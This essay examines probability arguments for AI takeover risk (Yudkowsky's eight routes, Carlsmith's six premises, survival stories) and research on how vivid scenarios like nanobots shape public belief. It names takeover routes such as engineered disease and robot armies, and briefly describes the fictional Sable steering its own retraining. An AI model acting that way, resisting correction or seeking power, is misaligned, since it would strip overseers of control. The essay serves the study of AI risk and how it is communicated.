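### Eight routes

Some invented numbers show how far such an argument can go. Suppose a takeover by nanobots needs four things. The AI must produce a design that works (probability 0.5), get people to make the first parts without understanding them (0.3), multiply the machines without anyone noticing (0.5) and reach everyone before people can respond (0.5). Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The whole route then has a probability of

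0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0375,

or 3.75 per cent. Now suppose there are eight routes of this size, such as an engineered disease, a robot army and a gradual takeover of the economy, and that the success of one tells us nothing about the others. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.0375)^8 ≈ 0.26.

Eight unlikely stories have produced a 26 per cent chance of disaster.

But the eight routes are not really separate. All of them might require, for example, that an AI can plan against people for a long time without being caught. Suppose the probability of that is 0.2, and that no route can work without it. If each route still has a 3.75 per cent chance overall, then its chance when the shared premise is true must be 0.0375 / 0.2, or 18.75 per cent. The chance that at least one works becomes

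0.2 × (1 − (1 − 0.1875)^8) ≈ 0.16.

Adding more routes now makes less and less difference.

| Number of routes | Chance that at least one works, if they are independent | Chance if all need the same premise, with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75% | 3.75% |
| 8 | 26% | 16% |
| 20 | 53% | 19.7% |
| 100 | 98% | 20.0% |

The last column can never pass 20 per cent, because listing more mechanisms can raise the total only up to the probability of the premises they share. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that almost every path ends in the same place is therefore mainly a claim about the shared premises, such as an AI's goals and its ability to outplan people. A sceptic who rejects those premises has no reason to change their mind when offered another mechanism.

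With the same numbers, a critic gains little by refuting one mechanism. If chemists proved that the nanobots could never work, seven routes would remain and the total would fall only from 16.2 to 15.3 per cent. If a critic instead showed that the shared premise had a probability of 0.1, the total would fall by half. Refuting one mechanism matters more when the same reason also counts against others. For instance, if an AI could not design new machines without years of visible experiments, it might not be able to design new diseases without them either.

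Details do count when a conclusion depends on them. Yudkowsky's scenario is often an argument that people would get no warning, and only the sudden, secret routes support that. If two of the eight are of this kind, the chance that at least one of those two works is

0.2 × (1 − 0.8125^2) ≈ 0.07.

A reader could accept a 16 per cent chance of a takeover and only a 7 per cent chance of one that nobody sees coming. Someone who thinks governments must act before there is any sign of trouble needs to defend the second figure.

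Disjunctive arguments are also easy to inflate. If eight independent routes each had a true chance of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 8 per cent. But a cautious person might think 1 per cent sounds overconfident and say 5 per cent for each, which raises the estimate to 34 per cent.

### Trump's six stages

People can make the reverse error by dividing an event into too many steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and his main example is a forecast by the American statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six things that Trump would have to do and gave each a probability of 50 per cent, and

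0.5^6 ≈ 0.016.

By the following spring Trump had done four of them. On Silver's figures, he then had a 25 per cent chance of doing the other two, but the odds on prediction markets, where people bet on events, were 74 per cent.

In a Facebook post that a reader later copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, Yudkowsky blamed three common faults. When people estimate the probability of each stage, they forget to assume that all the earlier ones have happened. They treat every stage as necessary when the outcome might happen without it. They also avoid very high and very low probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look impossible. He did not think the second fault mattered much in Silver's case.

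The first fault is the hardest to see, and another set of invented numbers may help. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that Trump was a very strong candidate, who would pass each stage with a probability of 0.95. Otherwise he was a weak one, who would pass each with a probability of 0.45. Before the campaign, his chance of passing any single stage was

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.5,

exactly as Silver said. But his chance of passing all six was

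0.1 × 0.95^6 + 0.9 × 0.45^6 ≈ 0.08,

which is five times as high as Silver's method gives. A weak candidate would probably have failed early, so each success makes it more likely that Trump was strong. After four successes the same assumptions give him a 68 per cent chance of passing the last two, quite near the markets' 74 per cent.

Silver gave a different diagnosis. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes him as admitting "a big mistake" in not basing his early forecasts on a statistical model. Morris (2016) reports that his team had at first compared Trump with earlier flimsy candidates such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed about the missing model and discussed Silver's suggestion that he should have started from 10 to 12 per cent. One surprising result cannot prove that the 2 per cent estimate was wrong,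 since a 2 per cent event happens one time in 50. Yudkowsky allowed that a low estimate in 2015 might not have been crazy, but he criticised how Silver had reached it.

### A fallacy or an excuse?

The example Yudkowsky criticised most harshly was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would succeed. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman multiplied about 30 probabilities and came out sceptical, and Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

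Kaufman replied that he had estimated each probability assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. He left out alternative routes because he thought one path much likelier than the rest. He also resented the suggestion that a motivated sceptic would list more stages, because he would have loved cryonics to work. In his post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he accepted that people can misuse the method, but he wanted to see more cases of it succeeding or failing before anyone called it a fallacy.

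The reader who reposted Yudkowsky's comments partly defended him. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3 per cent chance that a person would be frozen properly and stay frozen. If that did happen, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would make the later steps more likely too. It is very hard to imagine such a world correctly for 30 steps in a row.

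Other critics of the term object that multiplying conditional probabilities is correct. They say that people use the name to dismiss an estimate because it has several stages, without finding a mistake in it. I would add that refusing to divide a claim into parts makes it harder to inspect. Someone who announces a 95 per cent chance of disaster as a single judgement gives critics no particular figure to question. Well-informed readers can also trust multi-stage estimates too much. Arbital's reference entry *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that bad ones may seem more persuasive to people who have read about the conjunction fallacy.

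The dispute returned with a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. He divided the argument for extinction into five stages. He thought there was a 90 per cent chance that someone would build superintelligent AI that pursues goals, and a 30 per cent chance that training it on human feedback would fail to make it safe. If so, there was a 30 per cent chance that better methods would fail too, and then a 40 per cent chance that people would not catch a near miss and shut the AI down. Finally, he thought it 80 per cent likely that such an AI could defeat humanity. The total is

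0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026.

He called a 2.6 per cent chance of this disaster insanely high and said he had taken care to make each figure depend on the earlier ones.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered that saying so does not make it true. Bentham's Bulldog had defended his middling figures by appealing to general uncertainty about each step, and Harms showed that the same approach can produce a high risk of extinction. If you divide the next century into years and modestly give humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each, you get a 63 per cent chance of extinction. Harms also thought the five stages left out some routes to disaster, such as people using an obedient AI as a weapon, which Bentham's Bulldog had counted separately at 8 per cent.

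Bentham's Bulldog seems to treat the stages as too independent. If ordinary training failed to make AI safe, that would suggest the problem was harder than expected, so better methods would be more likely to fail too. Raising the third figure from 0.3 to 0.6 and the fourth from 0.4 to 0.6 triples the total to about 8 per cent, which is still far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares.

The nanobot example supports the last stage of the argument, which a fairly optimistic critic already gives a probability of 80 per cent without it. If a perfect example raised that probability to 100 per cent, his overall estimate would rise only from 2.6 to 3.2 per cent.

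### Six premises and no weapon

In his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith explicitly presents his argument as a conjunction of premises and assigns each one a probability, given that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
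| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build a version that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these AIs seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

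Carlsmith's premises multiply to about 5 per cent, an estimate he later decided was too low. None of them mentions nanobots, a pandemic or any other weapon. He also relied less than earlier writers on a sudden leap in AI's abilities or on one actor coming to dominate the world, each of which would have added another condition that had to hold. A convincing takeover mechanism would mainly affect the fifth premise, and even raising that premise to 100 per cent would bring the total to only about 13 per cent.

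The number of premises is partly a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) divides nearly the same argument differently, treating bad goals and power-seeking as separate claims and adding a claim that some AIs will know whether they are still in training. Accurate conditional probabilities give the same total however the argument is divided, but cautious estimates tend to give a lower total when there are more premises. If Carlsmith had split his fourth premise into three and given each part 65 per cent, his total would have fallen by more than half.

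Carlsmith thought this worry was reasonable, and an appendix to his report restates the argument with fewer premises. He still wanted to divide claims into parts, because an undivided claim can hide how many things it requires. A critic on LessWrong argued separately that AIs might take over even without strong incentives to build exactly the kind that Carlsmith defined. His 5 per cent estimate therefore covers one broad route to disaster, and the total risk from AI could be higher.

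### What has to go right

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If very powerful AI arrives, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The philosophers define destruction as extinction, near-extinction or the loss of people's ability to control their own lives, at any time in the next few thousand years.

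In a preprint of the paper, Cappelen and colleagues say they do not compare means of destruction such as military weapons, an engineered virus or gradual economic decline, and need only the claim that an extremely powerful AI could cause the destruction somehow. They argue that this puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who often call stories of disaster speculative without noticing that their own expectation of survival also depends on a story.

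The point about hidden assumptions is fair, but the sceptic does not have to pick one survival story any more than Yudkowsky has to pick one weapon. A detailed account of how everything turns out well is as improbable as one of how everyone dies, but survival could happen in any of the four ways or in several together.

Multiplying the chances that each of the four ways to survive fails, given that the previous ones have failed, also gives an estimate of the risk. Somebody who gives each way a 90 per cent chance of succeeding gets a 0.01 per cent chance of destruction. At 50 per cent each, the chance of destruction is 6.25 per cent, and at 10 per cent each, about 66 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues think that their objections to each survival story rule out the most optimistic figures and that the risk is at least 5 per cent.

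For example, a person who gives the first two ways an 80 per cent chance between them still has a 20 per cent chance of facing extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk below 5 per cent, they must then be more than 75 per cent confident that the AI's goals or human oversight will save everyone. This calculation is a useful test for anyone who feels sure that the risk is negligible, because it shows how much confidence they have to justify.

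Yudkowsky's complaint about middling figures also applies to this method, though here the effect favours the optimists. Cappelen and colleagues accept that there may be other survival stories, and adding a fifth at 50 per cent would halve the estimated chance of destruction. With six stories at 50 per cent each, it would be 1.6 per cent, the same figure Silver got for Trump by multiplying six stages.

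## What vivid scenarios do to readers' beliefs

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the danger "feels a lot more real" to some people when they vividly imagine one path to ruin. Critics think nanobots make the speaker sound foolish. The same listener might picture the danger more clearly and trust the speaker less.

Psychologists have studied for decades how imagining an event changes people's estimates of its probability. They have done far fewer experiments on AI, and nobody appears to have published one that compares the nanobot story's effect on readers with that of another takeover mechanism.

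### Imagining an event

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes two experiments with students. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than the others did. In the second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major end-of-season game, but the exercise did not affect predictions of the team's season record.

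Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the event they had imagined, but this had no further effect. Carroll interpreted the results to mean that events seem likelier when they come to mind easily. If so, a vivid story about AI could raise a reader's estimate of the risk without giving any good reason to raise it, and a badly argued story might do this as effectively as a careful one.

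Elections and football seasons are easy to imagine, but Carlsmith found nanobots hard to picture. Some research on juries suggests that ease of imagining matters. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder defendant who said a DNA match was a coincidence. They took the claim more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. By the same reasoning, an example of AI takeover would help most when listeners can picture it, so diseases and robots would be better examples than diamond-like bacteria.

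### Naming examples

According to Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves, so the same event can seem more probable when its description is more detailed, for instance when it splits a general possibility into named cases. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, compared this to how a coastline measures longer on a more detailed map.

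In one study, 59 doctors at Stanford read a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the chances of two illnesses and of "none of the above", which they put at 50 per cent. The other half saw the same list with three more illnesses added. Those three and "none of the above" covered exactly the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list, but the doctors gave them a total of 69 per cent.

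The researchers then described a heart attack patient to 52 doctors in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of only one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14 per cent for dying in hospital, 26 per cent for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55 per cent for living one to ten years and 69 per cent for living longer. Exactly one of these must happen, so the estimates should add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to 164. Someone who considers a pandemic, a robot army and nanobots one at a time could overestimate the probability of each in the same way.

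Naming specific cases also affected decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with fever and a headache to 148 medical students. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20 per cent recommended a brain scan, compared with 32 per cent when it also named four others.

The evidence is much weaker when people make a single judgement about a general possibility and the question only mentions an example. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, tested this with 162 students in Britain and the United States. One question was about Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Others judged the same possibility worded as "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets".

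Across the questions, the average estimate was 56 per cent with no example, 57 per cent with a fitting one such as tarantulas, and 45 per cent with a poorly fitting one such as horses. Hadjichristidis and colleagues concluded that the increase Tversky and Koehler predicted is "not a robust phenomenon". Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found that typical examples had no effect and untypical ones lowered estimates. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, found conditions in which people's separate estimates for a complete set of possibilities add up to less than 100 per cent rather than more.

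This is the closest general psychology comes to predicting that mentioning nanobots would backfire. If a listener thinks nanobots are a strange and unlikely way for anyone to die, "an AI could kill everyone with nanobots or in some other way" might sound less probable to them than "an AI could kill everyone", although the two claims mean the same thing.

The effect of an untypical example should depend on the reader. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, explain that such an example lowers people's probability estimate when they find it less likely than the examples they would have thought of themselves, and raises it when they find it more likely. A nanobot example might therefore persuade an enthusiast for Drexler's ideas but put off a chemist.

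In the 2001 experiment, some students memorised a list that included the poorly fitting example, then answered the question without the example in it. Their average estimate was 55 per cent, practically the same as with no example. This loosely suggests that mentioning nanobots earlier in a conversation would do less harm than making them part of the claim.

Later work on the diversity of examples gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's wish to tell many stories. In four experiments with 1,115 people in total, Hadjichristidis and colleagues compared lists of similar examples with lists of varied ones. People thought an Italian businessman was more likely to visit "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". In a small pilot study, estimates for questions with no examples fell between those for similar and varied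 lists. A set of stories that all ended with a new kind of microbe might therefore persuade fewer people than a set that included a microbe, a financial collapse and a robot army.

### Arguments about AI

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls from 2024 in which Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested arguments about AI on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the largest poll. People estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated the chance again.

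In the largest poll, 65 per cent of people kept the same estimate, 20 per cent raised it and 15 per cent lowered it. The average rose by only about 1.3 points, from 24 per cent. One argument was a decoy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. A reader calling a story compelling is therefore poor evidence that it changed their mind.

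The first poll listed counterarguments under each argument. Of its 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. There are well-known counterarguments to nanobot scenarios, so a listener who looks them up after a talk may react quite differently from one who hears only the talk.

Arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of control raised estimates most, followed by those about hostile or superior machines. An appeal to expert opinion did worst. One reader suggested this was because it mentioned a 5 per cent chance of extinction, lower than many people's starting estimates. Even in the largest poll, only about 45 people read each of the eleven arguments, so chance may explain much of the ranking.

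AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* also says little about mechanisms. In the argument closest to Yudkowsky's, about capable AIs whose goals conflict with human welfare, it says that such systems would "gain the power to achieve their goals" but does not say how.

### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured how an audience reacted to the case in the 2025 book. Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard in March 2026. Greg Kestin, a physicist there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered the same survey before and after the event, estimating the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely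 unimpeded.

The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median answer moved up one step on the survey's scale, from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent. People who knew little about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most.

| Knowledge of the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
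| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about the arguments. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so their results show very little.

Kestin and Soares had no comparison group. Soares was studying the effect of his own talk, and listeners may have felt pressure to give the higher numbers he wanted. The audience was also unusual, with a median estimate of around 50 per cent before the talk, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

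Counterarguments reversed the effect in the first AI Impacts poll but not at Harvard, possibly because Soares was there to answer them, whereas the poll's participants read them without replies. A reader of the AI Impacts post had suggested adding a reply after each counterargument. But the Harvard survey measured the effect of the whole evening, so it can't separate the influence of any story from that of the arguments, the questioning or Soares himself.

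*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* surveyed Americans and Dutch people before and after they saw news articles or videos about existential risk from AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tested how safety arguments affected the views of 111 AI experts.

### Danger that people will act on

People may believe a danger is real without wanting to do anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The researchers wrote 18 messages on six themes. Each participant saw 15 sets of four and chose the most and least compelling message in each.

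Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst overall. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, but the researchers thought worries about world events at the time had probably helped them. One message told a short story about an AI that was a good therapist until it made somebody doubt what was real. It did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole mental health theme, so vivid storytelling evidently does not help every message.

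Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction stories fail because people cannot connect them with their own lives, and they cite "swarms of nanomachines" as something without precedent in human experience. They also suggest that readers underestimate exponential growth, which makes *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers tested neither and say they have no direct experimental evidence that these effects apply to AI. Their experiment compared broad themes, so it cannot show whether stories about nanobots do worse than stories about another route to extinction.

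One objection is that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion although no one had experienced a full nuclear war. The researchers reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many could remember bombed cities. By the same reasoning, stories about an engineered disease should now have an advantage, because most adults remember the Covid-19 pandemic.

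Stories might also feel closer if they were about the reader. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives under different government policies. The stories made distant risks feel closer. The AI mostly supplied concrete details, while participants supplied emotion and their own point of view.

The effect on people's policy views was less consistent. Compared with reading a ready-made description, writing a story changed views on satellite cybersecurity by 0.54 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), which is a fairly large effect, but changed views on science funding by only 0.16. Compared with writing about something unrelated, writing a story changed views on science funding by 0.10, too little to distinguish from chance. Making a danger feel close therefore may or may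 not change what people want done about it, and these results may not apply to extinction by nanobots, a much stranger topic than either.

### What polls ask

YouGov, a polling company, asked 1,000 American adults in April 2023 how concerned they were about the end of the human race. Before the poll mentioned any cause, 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same poll, 46 per cent were concerned that AI would end the human race, 53 per cent that a pandemic would and 66 per cent that nuclear weapons would.

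YouGov called the higher figures for single causes an example of the conjunction fallacy. The list of causes may also have reminded people of dangers they had forgotten. Concern rose much more when the poll named a familiar danger such as nuclear war than when it named AI. The AI figure was only 3 points above the general one, about the poll's margin of error.

In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Nuclear war came first, chosen by 55 per cent, followed by a pandemic at 26 per cent. "Robots / artificial intelligence" got 16 per cent, one point ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis. YouGov did not ask respondents how they thought an AI would cause extinction.

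Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines objections to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Among people who gave reasons for disagreeing, 23.4 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 8.8 per cent said that AI would be under our control. A believable mechanism might help persuade these people. It would do less to persuade those who said that other problems were more urgent, or the 5 per cent who thought AI was not sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough to do harm.

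### What communicators choose

Without direct evidence, people who explain AI risk have relied on their own judgement. A 2022 collection of short arguments for AI safety included Yudkowsky's original route from ordering proteins to building nanotechnology. The compiler warned that technology executives, machine learning researchers and perhaps policymakers would find it "a very bizarre statement", and advised using it only when a valuable opportunity clearly arose, for example with people who already knew something about futurism. That fits the research on untypical examples, since such listeners are less likely to find nanobots strange, but the advice was the compiler's opinion, not a test result.

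AI in Context changed the Sable story for its video version, and its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives two reasons. The video had to cover both the story and the book's main arguments in 40 minutes, so AI in Context simplified the plot, for example by leaving out the several waves of the book's pandemic. It also wanted Sable to resemble existing AI more closely.

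In the book, Sable thinks mostly in long lists of numbers and works as a single mind spread across 200,000 chips. In the video, it reasons in small pieces of text, as current language models do, and runs as many separate copies. The video's Sable also retrains itself directly, whereas the book's Sable arranges its thoughts so that its makers' next round of training changes it the way it wants.

AI in Context changed how the AI thinks to show that a dangerous situation might not require a major breakthrough, because more capable versions of existing technology could be enough. It did not consider the book unrealistic. Writers who replace nanobots with diseases and robots give a similar reason for their changes. AI in Context did not say that it had tried both versions on an audience. Even a very large number of views would show only that people had watched the video, not that they believed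 it.

### An experiment that would help

A direct test would give randomly chosen groups different versions of a short argument, all attributed to the same named speaker. One version would say only that a superintelligence would find some way to kill everyone. Three others would each add a method: a pandemic, an army of robots, or self-copying machines made of diamond-like material. Another would describe the machines but present them only as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. A control group would read an unrelated text of the same length.

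Everyone would then estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by *any* means, since the example is supposed to support that claim. In separate questions, they would rate how real the danger felt and how knowledgeable and sensible the speaker seemed, and say what governments should do. The last answer would show whether a pandemic story mainly makes people want better defences against pandemics. Asking again some weeks later would show whether any change lasted.

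The study would have to be fairly large. A common rule of thumb for having an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations is that each group needs about

16 / d²

people. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take 400 people in each of the six groups, or 2,400 altogether. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 9,600. Groups of about 45, like those in the largest AI Impacts poll, could reliably show only differences of about 0.6, which is larger than most of the effects on policy views that Ashkinaze and colleagues found.

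The researchers should also recruit enough people with scientific training to analyse them separately. If titotal is right about the "gullibility filter", chemists and biologists will trust the speaker less after hearing about diamondoid bacteria, even if the general public does not. If the nanobot version made the danger feel more real to most people but lowered scientists' trust in the speaker, Yudkowsky and his critics would each be right about part of the audience.
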